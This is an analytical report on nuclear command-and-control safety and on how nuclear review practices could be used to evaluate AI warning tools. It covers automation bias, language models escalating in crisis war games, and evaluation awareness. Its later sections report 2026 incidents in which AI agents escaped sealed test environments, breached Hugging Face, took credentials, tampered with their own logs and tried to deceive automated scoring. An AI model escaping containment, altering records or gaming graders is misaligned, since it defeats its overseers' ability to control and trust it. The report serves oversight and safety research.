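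A correct finding leads to change only if someone has the power and the motive to act on it. In 1974, Sandia's engineers had the access and the knowledge but not the power to act. By contrast, a defence secretary's order backed the Kirkpatrick committee's submarine safe.

Publicity can give officials a reason to fix a fault, as it seems to have done with the SRAM-A missile in 1990, but it works best when outsiders can understand the fault and embarrassed officials can fix it quickly. Slow problems, such as poor morale or ageing equipment, need someone to check every year whether the repair worked, as congressional auditors did after 2014. The American cases are too few to show which of these qualities matters most, and several are hard to interpret because the end of the Cold War removed some of the dangers that reviewers had been trying to remove.

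Secrecy limits what outsiders can judge. They can check the logic of a safety argument and count the recommendations that officials have closed, but they cannot see the locks' present failure rates, how the command system performed in a simulated cyber attack, or what the review that ended in 2024 found. They also do not know how many near misses there have been. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation notes that a Soviet satellite exploded in orbit on 24 October 1962 and that, according to the astronomer Bernard Lovell, the explosion led the United States to believe a massive missile attack was under way. It says that NORAD's logs for those days are still classified, so the claim is difficult to confirm or dismiss.

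Other nuclear-armed states publish even less than the United States, so the known near misses are mainly American and the worldwide count is almost certainly too low. Secret files could also record cases where safeguards worked, such as backups that caught a fault early, so outsiders cannot tell whether the full record would make the safeguards look more or less reliable.

Sagan thought that people who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe indefinitely should have to prove it, and Borrie complained 20 years later that this had still not happened. The demand is reasonable for a particular lock or warning computer, because its operator has the evidence and can show it to cleared reviewers. It is harder to apply to nuclear deterrence as a whole. Waltz believed that nuclear weapons make major wars much less likely, and anyone who wants to give them up, or make them much slower to use, is also making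 an untested prediction.

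## How is AI entering nuclear command and control, and who checks it?

The United States is replacing much of the equipment that carries nuclear warnings and orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, this equipment consists of an estimated 250 systems, and maintaining and modernising it will cost about $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Some of the new equipment will use artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the old apparently already does. The designs and test results are secret, so the public evidence is mostly general statements by commanders, recollections of former officials, and reports by research groups that rarely name specific systems.

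### What is in use and what is only planned

Accounts differ partly because "AI" covers very different things. It can mean a program that recognises a missile's heat in satellite data, or a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and can summarise reports and answer questions. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), which may be describing the same equipment, calls the existing warning systems semi-automated and treats the gains from AI as still to come.

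The Federation of American Scientists also brought together more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research in February 2026. Its report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), treats it as established that AI is already in parts of the command system, but does not identify those parts.

Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems. But Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses at the Pentagon are "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Their account of the United States is more convincing because it is more specific. They name one current nuclear use, protecting the command system's computers from hackers, and one recent conventional use,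 supporting intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. No comparable detail is public for Russia or China.

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes him as also saying that the command needed data scientists and better computing platforms to make full use of AI, which suggests that much of the work still lay ahead.

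| Function | Publicly reported use | Planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Simple forms of AI in sensors | Combining satellite, radar and other data more quickly |
| Intelligence and planning | Conventional operations | Predicting how an enemy would react to a strike, recommending targets |
| Communications | Work on cyber defence | Routing messages automatically |
| Maintenance | Computer models of ageing warheads | Predicting when command equipment will fail |
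| Advice to the president | None known | Summarising information and comparing options |
| Launch decision | None known | Officials reject it |

Journalists have inferred more about AI's role in nuclear operations than officials have confirmed. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and commanders' statements that AI is moving into "left of launch" work, predicting an enemy's missile launch and disabling the missiles beforehand. Such a system could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it were outside every country's nuclear command system and people controlled every weapon, because a government that thought AI could find its hidden missiles might fire them early. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses the risks to command systems separately from the risks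 to a country's ability to retaliate.

### The rules on human control

The main American rule on AI in nuclear command and control began as a minor addition to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had recommended limits on the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon officials found the idea strange, and that it was included almost because they had "bigger fish to fry".

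The review includes a commitment to keep a person in the loop for every step that is "critical to informing and executing decisions" on starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" means that the commitment covers the launch order and also the warnings and advice that lead to it.

Other governments have made narrower promises. In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in stating the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches, according to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms control official at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement" and that the two governments had put the same sentence into their separate accounts of the meeting. That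 sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information used to make it.

Congress added its own statement in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which says that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the checking of orders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* overstates both section 1638 and the 2024 statement by citing them as laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions. Section 1638 is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", and the quoted text sets no penalty and appoints nobody to check compliance.

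All three commitments appear to stand, but a president could abandon two of them without asking Congress:

- Cotton repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word in March 2025, after the change of administration, and the Congressional Research Service still quoted it in January 2026. No public withdrawal is known.
- Scharre and Depp still described China's statement as a valuable first step in June 2026. It has no means of verification.
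- The Congressional Research Service was also still citing section 1638 in January 2026, after Congress had passed the next year's defence act. Only Congress can repeal it.

Congress may add more rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the House committee's version would set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. It would also speed up the approval of new AI models. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's version calls for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Both committees approved their bills in June 2026. In October, the Center for American Progress'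 *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong limits into the final act.

### What a person in the loop may not see

A person can approve every step of a nuclear decision and still have little control over it if a machine chooses what that person sees. Suppose a warning program wrongly reports an attack. An officer who examined the sensor data would recognise the mistake 95 times out of 100. But if he trusts the program and examines the data only one time in five, he catches just 19 of every 100 false reports (0.2 × 0.95) and passes on 81 instead of five, even though a human is in the loop in both cases.

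Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that it can leave a person watching the machine make the decision instead of making it themselves, an arrangement often called "human on the loop".

A program can also mislead by leaving things out. In most of the Cold War false alarms, officers dismissed the warning partly because other sensors had detected nothing. A summary that listed only detections would hide that evidence. A program that combined the satellite and radar data would also recreate the danger of a shared computer, since one fault could corrupt both. Errors could also be harder to spot than in June 1980, when the false data looked wrong, because a language model can make a false account read smoothly and confidently.

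Machines already select information for nuclear commanders, and nobody could read every satellite signal unaided, so human control cannot mean that people examine everything. A more useful requirement would be that officers can always see some sensor data that has not passed through the AI system, and have time to look at it. The 2022 sentence does not include this requirement or define which actions are "critical".

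A president's control over what happens after the decision is just as unclear. Vaddi described a future in which the president approves a general attack option and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike the targets. He said the United States has no such nuclear weapons now. McGuire thought that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but that commanders would delegate many later decisions. He would still ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. He also noted American concern about accidents with Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo.

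Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues for agreements that turn the principle into practical safeguards.

### How language models behave in crisis games

Researchers have tested language models by having them play national leaders in invented crises. In the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each game, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to a nuclear attack. Each game began with an invasion, a cyber attack or no crisis.

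All five models in the experiment escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or behave safely. All five are now obsolete, so the experiment is mainly useful as a starting point.

In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave several newer models 400 foreign-policy scenarios instead of a continuous game. Their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* found that some models recommended escalation much more readily than others. The models also often recommended milder actions for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain. That bias could be serious in a tool meant to predict what Russia or China would do.

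In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) reports that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the simulated conflicts, which would be 20 of the 21 games. This was mostly limited use on the battlefield, and full-scale attacks on the other country were rare. None of the models chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because a president responding to a missile warning has only minutes.

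The 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. The games put no real lives at risk, and the rules offered nuclear weapons as one of the moves. The models had learned about nuclear war from books, articles and fiction, because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Twenty-one games between the same three models are also weak evidence of how a different model, or the same model with different instructions, would behave.

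It is also unclear whether people would do better. ChinaTalk describes AI systems in war games as more trigger-happy than humans, but testing that would require people to play the same game under the same rules, and Payne's players were all models. No government says it plans to let a chatbot act as president, either. The games are better evidence against the narrower assumption that a model that is cautious in ordinary use will give cautious advice in a nuclear crisis.

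### The case for limited use

McGuire thinks excluding AI from the whole command system would be a serious mistake, because AI could greatly improve early warning. Vaddi argues that if AI analysed an attack even a few minutes faster than people could, the president would have longer to decide whether to respond at once or wait. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agrees that better detection could prevent some close calls, but warns that AI needs large amounts of accurate training data, and real nuclear conflict provides almost none.

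The lack of data matters less for some tasks than for others. Warning satellites have recorded many real missile tests, so engineers can check whether a program recognises a launch. Engineers have far fewer examples of convincing false alarms, and none of a large nuclear attack.

Any time AI saves might also be lost if commanders used the faster analysis to act sooner, leaving the president with no more time to decide. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon promises an "AI-first" military that adopts the technology quickly. One speaker at the Federation of American Scientists meeting argued that slow decisions can help calm a crisis because they give governments time to talk.

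Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, accepts that AI should never decide on nuclear use but wants planners to use it to predict an enemy's reactions. In his hypothetical example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might predict a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam, and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one opinion among several.

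It is hard to know whether such probability estimates are accurate. By the 3/n rule, planners would need about 150 similar crises without an attack on Hawaii to be confident that the chance was below 2 per cent, and they have none. Peters says it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict better than humans, but nobody can yet show that it can. A model that escalates when it plays a leader might also predict that real leaders will escalate, and planners who believed that prediction might see a reason to strike first. The safest use of the model may be to suggest reactions that planners had overlooked, without assigning them probabilities.

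The case for using AI is strongest for tasks where people can check the result and a mistake does limited harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies predictive maintenance as one opportunity. If a program wrongly predicts that a radio will fail, technicians inspect a working radio. But a program that missed a real fault could leave a command post without communications, so it should supplement regular inspections, not replace them.

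### Who would check the systems?

At present, most of the checking falls to the organisations that build or use the systems. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office tests military AI in general, and Strategic Command is responsible for the nuclear command system. The most detailed proposal for testing nuclear AI comes from the Federation of American Scientists memo, which a fellow wrote for one of its policy programmes. It asks the Pentagon, Strategic Command and the agency that maintains the warheads to write a common framework covering three kinds of test:

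1. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents false information, using data like those it would handle in service.
2. Operators would work with the system when they were tired, distracted or under pressure, so that evaluators could see whether they still questioned it.
3. Red teams would attack the system, for instance by corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in the material it reads.

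The second test addresses automation bias, which a test of the software alone would miss. The framework's main weakness is its lack of independence. The digital office and Strategic Command would apply it, so the command that wants the tools would help to judge them. In 1990 the Drell panel criticised the same arrangement in warhead safety studies. The memo would also add the digital office and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which would bring in more expertise but no outsiders.

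*Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) presents a framework that the European Leadership Network, a London research group, designed for any nuclear-armed state. It covers several new technologies besides AI. Officials would work through a checklist of open-ended questions about technical faults, human error and effects on international stability, then choose measures such as training or public pledges. A government could do this without revealing anything, which may make the framework acceptable to China or Russia. But the checklist sets no standard for passing, and a government that assesses itself can stop when the answers become awkward.

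In 2026, NTI called for every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that account for AI. It argues that governments are already adding AI to nuclear systems without the necessary safety and security frameworks. Unlike the other two proposals, this one would bring in independent reviewers, but it is less specific about how they should test an AI system. It would work best combined with the memo's tests, which an independent committee could order and observe.

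An article in War on the Rocks proposes a stricter standard, a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch that every state would have to meet, as regulators require of civil nuclear plants. A numerical limit would expose a system that had a human in the loop but was still dangerous. But proving compliance would be very hard. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* finds that even the overall probability that the American system would carry out a valid order is unknown. The military keeps its performance data secret, and it is unclear to outsiders how it measures the reliability of AI. Engineers could support a one-in-a-million limit for warheads because they had physical reasons to expect two switches to fail independently, but nobody can yet give that kind of explanation for what a large language model will do.

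A review also becomes out of date when somebody changes the software or uses it for a new task. A program introduced to sort maintenance reports might later sort warning data. The Federation of American Scientists report therefore suggests "firebreaks", which would require new testing and approval before a tool moves to a more sensitive task. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

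The last American fail-safe review ended in 2024, and the government has not said whether the review examined AI. Even if it did, it could not have assessed the tools that Cotton was still planning in March 2025.

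## Which nuclear review methods suit AI-assisted decision systems?

Suppose a government wants to install an AI tool that reads satellite and radar data and tells a warning officer whether an attack is under way. To decide whether the tool is safe enough, reviewers could borrow six practices used for nuclear weapons. Most of these work well for the things around the tool, such as its connections, the officer, and the organisation that runs it. They work less well for the learned model inside it, a program that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote.

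| Practice | Counterpart for a warning tool | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Name the outcomes to rule out | A short list of forbidden results | Well, if people can tell when one has happened |
| Rest the safety claim on a small isolated part | Simple controls outside the model | Well, if engineers test the isolation |
| Require a signal that cannot arise by chance | A code the tool cannot obtain | Well against faults, less well against an AI that can search for the code |
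| Send approval by a separate path | An officer with data from another source | Well, if the officer really checks |
| Test under abnormal conditions with red teams | Corrupted data, tired staff, simulated attacks | Partly; tests find faults but cannot show there are none |
| Independent review with follow-up | Outside evaluators with full access | Well, but AI companies still set the terms |

### Why a model is harder to test than a capacitor

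A weak link, the part that disables a warhead early in a fire, fails because of the properties of its material. Engineers can burn hundreds of copies, find the temperature at which they fail, and explain why. The next copy made will fail at almost the same temperature, whether in a laboratory fire or a runway fire.

A learned model's behaviour on new data does not follow from its test results in this way. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained for long tasks, which failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access while it built new tests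 and better monitoring.

Suppose the warning tool makes no errors in 3,000 tests. By the 3/n rule, its error rate is probably below one in 1,000, but only for situations like those in the tests. If one real situation in 100 is unlike any of them, and the tool gets half of those wrong, its overall error rate is at least one in 200 (0.01 × 0.5). More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, and a nuclear crisis is likely to be unlike the situations tested.

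A model can also change after the tests. If the developer retrains it, the 3,000 results come from an old version. A government could forbid updates, but the data the model receives would still change as other countries built new missiles.

Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing a finished model. The problem mainly concerns large language models. A small program that only classifies heat signals is unlikely to distinguish a test from real use.

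Warhead designers also relied on calculations that later proved wrong. But they had a physical explanation for each barrier, and they could check it step by step and correct it.

### Naming what must not happen

The limits Carl Walske set in 1968 were useful partly because they applied to a clearly defined physical event, a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT. Designers and critics could therefore at least agree on which outcome they were debating.

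Officials can also list an outcome to prevent before they know how to set a numerical limit for it. The panel that reported to the House Armed Services Committee in 1990 noted that the Department of Energy had just added a standard for preventing the scattering of plutonium, but still had no numerical limit. The department defined "prevent" as minimising the possibility, so the standard did not require eliminating it.

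Reviewers of the warning tool could rule out four outcomes:

- The tool sends a message on the network that carries launch orders.
- The tool's report of an attack reaches the president before an officer has compared it with data from another source.
- The tool hides the fact that a working sensor has detected nothing.
- The tool causes officers to dismiss a real attack.

Such a list would be more useful than a promise to keep a human in the loop, which describes an arrangement rather than a result.

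The method works poorly for harm that builds up slowly. If a tool's daily summaries made an enemy look slightly more aggressive than it was, no single summary would break a rule, but after a year officers might be much more likely to believe a false warning.

It is also harder to apply to AI agents that do many kinds of work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents faked results or tried to hide what they had done. Instruments can measure a nuclear yield, but counting these incidents requires someone to judge what each user intended.

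### Resting the claim on a small part

Sandia's engineers could not predict what every wire in a burning bomber would do, so they based their safety claim on a few simple parts they could understand very well, called strong and weak links.

Physical isolation is probably the most useful idea for AI, because it does not require anyone to understand the model. Engineers could connect an AI warning tool to one screen and give it no physical route to the network that carries orders. A reviewer could check that by inspecting the cables.

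A stop control can also be small and separate. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI has built a "control room" that can, within 35 seconds, stop its research models from producing output. It works through the computers that run the models, so each research team does not have to build its own off switch.

OpenAI also wants a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alarm in time, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The bombers of 1957 followed the same principle, turning back unless ordered to continue. But pausing is a safe default only if people can manage without the system. Stopping a training run causes delay and costs money, but if a warning tool shut down during a real attack, officers could be unable to see what was happening unless they could still read the sensor data themselves.

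Test incidents at AI companies in 2026 show what can happen when developers assume a test environment is isolated instead of proving it. In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment it believed was sealed. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week later.

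Anthropic had similar failures. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that its Claude models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be closed, then entered real organisations' systems. In September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training, and OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

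A warhead's barrier has to withstand heat, impact and stray current, but an AI agent with a difficult task and plenty of time may search for a gap by trying thousands of routes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on a sealed environment alone to contain highly capable models. The company now combines a sealed environment with monitoring and other protections, and favours training its most advanced models without live internet access.

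The agents in these incidents could write and run programs. A warning tool that only classifies sensor data could not break out this way, so its isolation would mainly have to keep hackers out and stop faults from spreading.

### A code that a machine might find

A strong link responds only to a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The signal need not be secret, because disclosing it does not make stray current more likely to reproduce it.

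The counterpart for an AI system is a code that it needs before it can do anything serious, such as sending a warning beyond the command post. An officer could hold the code on a card, much as the president carries a card to prove his identity.

But an AI system's output is not random noise. A program that tried 1,000 patterns a second could try every pattern of 20 long or short pulses, about a million in all, in about 17 minutes. If it found the right pattern in a manual, it would need only one attempt. The agents in the July incident obtained secret keys and credentials inside OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The code for an AI system therefore has to be secret, and the lock has to shut after a few wrong attempts. Such a code is more like that of a permissive action link, which has to stop a person, than like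 a strong link's signal.

After the false alarm of June 1980, engineers made NORAD's routine line checks look different from attack warnings. An AI system's summaries and exercise messages should likewise look nothing like sensor data. The equipment rather than the model should add the distinguishing mark, because a language model can imitate almost any format it has seen.

### What happens when the officer defers?

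On American submarines, the sealed code and the combination to the safe reach the crew by separate routes, so a forger would need both. The equivalent for the warning tool would be an officer who checks its output against sensor data that has not passed through it.

If the tool is wrong in one case in 100, and an officer who checks its reports independently accepts one in 100 of its mistakes, the officer will accept a wrong report in one case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

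Now suppose the officer simply defers to the tool in 30 per cent of cases. He accepts every mistake in those cases and one in 100 of the rest:

0.01 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.00307

This is about one case in 330, roughly 30 times the original rate, although the tool has not changed and the officer is as careful as before whenever he checks.

| How often the officer defers | How often a mistake gets past both |
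|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% of cases | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 30% of cases | about 1 in 330 |
| Always | 1 in 100 |

Training the officer to check better would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from the cases he does not check. If he missed only one mistake in 1,000 when he checked, the rate would fall from one in 326 to one in 333. If he deferred without checking in 15 per cent of cases instead of 30, the risk would nearly halve.

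A more accurate tool would help much more. If it were wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the overall error rate could not exceed one in 1,000 even if the officer always deferred to it. This is a serious argument for accepting some deference. But the tool's few remaining mistakes may come in unfamiliar situations, when the officer's check matters most, and by then he may be out of practice.

The 30 per cent figure is an assumption, because no government has published how often its nuclear warning officers defer to a computer. The Federation of American Scientists memo on AI in nuclear command calls for tests with tired and distracted operators, but reports no results.

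Such an experiment should need fairly few trials. Researchers could plant 100 mistakes in the tool's output during routine exercises. Officers who always checked would accept about one of them, while officers who deferred 30 per cent of the time would accept about 31. Showing that officers accept fewer than one mistake in 100 would take about 300 trials without a failure, far fewer than the millions needed to prove a warhead safe by testing alone. The exercises would have to feel real, since people who expect planted mistakes may check more carefully.

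The investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides some informal evidence about deference, though it involved AI systems checking other AI systems. OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood more than 1,000 extremely long records of what the agents had done. The researchers had only a few days, so they used AI to help read the records. The Indian Express reported that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents' reasoning often swayed this AI analysis, and that the main problem was that it was "very credulous".

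The AI doing the reading was similar to the AI under investigation, so they may have shared weaknesses. A government that used one language model to check another's warnings would risk the same kind of common-cause failure. The researchers noticed the problem and had days to think about it, whereas a warning officer would have minutes.

### Red teams and recognisable tests

Warhead engineers could list most of the abnormal conditions that mattered, such as fire, impact, crushing and lightning, and could reproduce many of them. The panel led by Sidney Drell still wanted red teams, made up of people from outside the weapon's development team, to start work during the design stage.

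Apollo Research similarly argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Outsiders who first see a model shortly before its release also learn little about how its developer uses it internally or responds to alarms.

A red team could test the warning tool on past false alarms, such as the moonrise of 1960, the exercise data of 1979 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. But a language model's training data probably includes accounts of all three, so the model might give the right answer by repeating those accounts. The red team would therefore need to invent new cases with the same structure.

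OpenAI says it continually uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of its sealed environments. These models can try far more routes than people could, and they attack the barrier much as a real agent would. But they may overlook the same gaps as the models that OpenAI used to design or check the barrier. They are also not independent in the Drell panel's sense, because OpenAI both built the environments and runs the tests.

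The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the company's training guidelines, developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level above which work must stop. Developers can sometimes detect this recognition in the reasoning that a model writes out, but they would miss it if the model wrote nothing about the test.

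Tests of AI systems can therefore give strong evidence of danger but only weak evidence of safety. If a tool mistakes the Moon for an attack, reviewers have found a definite flaw, whereas a pass mainly shows that the tool can handle that case.

### What outsiders could see

Independent reviews of nuclear weapons worked best when reviewers saw how people behaved in practice and someone with power acted on the findings. AI companies are starting to give outside reviewers access, but the companies decide how much access to give.

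OpenAI allowed three researchers from METR and Redwood to investigate the July attack. They spent six days in its offices and could read the agents' records only there. OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the break-in, although the agents' activity had lasted about two months. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team discovered only on its last day that the agents had organised themselves in a complex way.

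The review still corrected an important mistake, which was many people's belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Forlini reports that, according to the researchers, the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. A company that believed the agents were after the answers might have protected those and left the scoring system exposed.

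The agents had also gained extensive control over OpenAI's own computers, but this was outside the investigation's scope. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought the researchers might therefore have missed the most important part. Congress tried to avoid this problem in 2021 by telling reviewers to examine nuclear weapons, command systems and warning sensors together.

The agents had also tampered with the logs of their own actions, much as somebody at Malmstrom Air Force Base altered evidence in 1962. OpenAI's guidelines now recommend storing such logs in a form that nobody can change.

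Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, argues that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, they can get it to AI systems too. She is right that trade secrets are a poor reason to keep reviewers out. But the American government owns its nuclear weapons and can order its contractors to cooperate, while AI companies choose whether to let reviewers in.

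In September 2026 leaders of several AI companies supported the idea of "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others set out what this should require:

- Evaluators keep full control over what they write, and no payment depends on what they find.
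- They have no other significant business with the company.
- Each company admits several evaluation groups and lets them publish their disagreements.

The companies have met these conditions only in part. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. But the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. This is a milder form of the conflict of interest that the Drell panel found in weapon safety studies.

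In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

Follow-up is the weakest part. AI companies have no equivalent of the congressional auditors who had a legal right to return each year to follow up the 2014 nuclear reviews. METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents, with the power to run the models and study their training data. That would let them test an explanation instead of only reading records. Reviewers of a military warning tool would also need security clearances and would have to return whenever the model changed.

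### Can a safety case hold it together?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have used safety cases for nuclear plants since 1965. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed them for advanced AI. A developer might argue, for example, that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one.

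OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs for their most advanced models. Several senior managers would review each set of documents, and any of them could stop the run. This veto gives real power to a manager who has doubts, but all the reviewers work for a company that wants the model. The guidelines cover training but not use.

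OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. Critics from safety engineering also think AI developers have been using the term without following the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The case for an aircraft engine's safety rests on careful decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI developers who do not adopt such methods cannot justify using safety cases by citing their success in other industries.

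OpenAI partly meets this criticism in its guidelines by asking for safety documents during training. The other danger is that people write a safety case to approve a decision they have already made, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds and wants developers to focus on collecting evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a possible remedy, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

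Probabilistic risk assessment could supply some of the evidence. Analysts list the ways a disaster could happen, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. This helps them compare remedies. The calculation about the officer and the warning tool, a very small example, shows that reducing deference would do far more than training the officer to check better.

Its final figure is much less trustworthy. Suppose officers might defer to the tool in anywhere from 5 to 60 per cent of cases, and the tool might be wrong in anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent of cases during a crisis. The chance that the tool is wrong and officers defer to it could then be anywhere from one in 2,000 to about one in 17. Warhead engineers could narrow such a range with physical explanations and tests of each part. Exercises could narrow the estimate of deference fairly quickly, but no one can collect a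 large sample of real nuclear crises to measure the tool's error rate.
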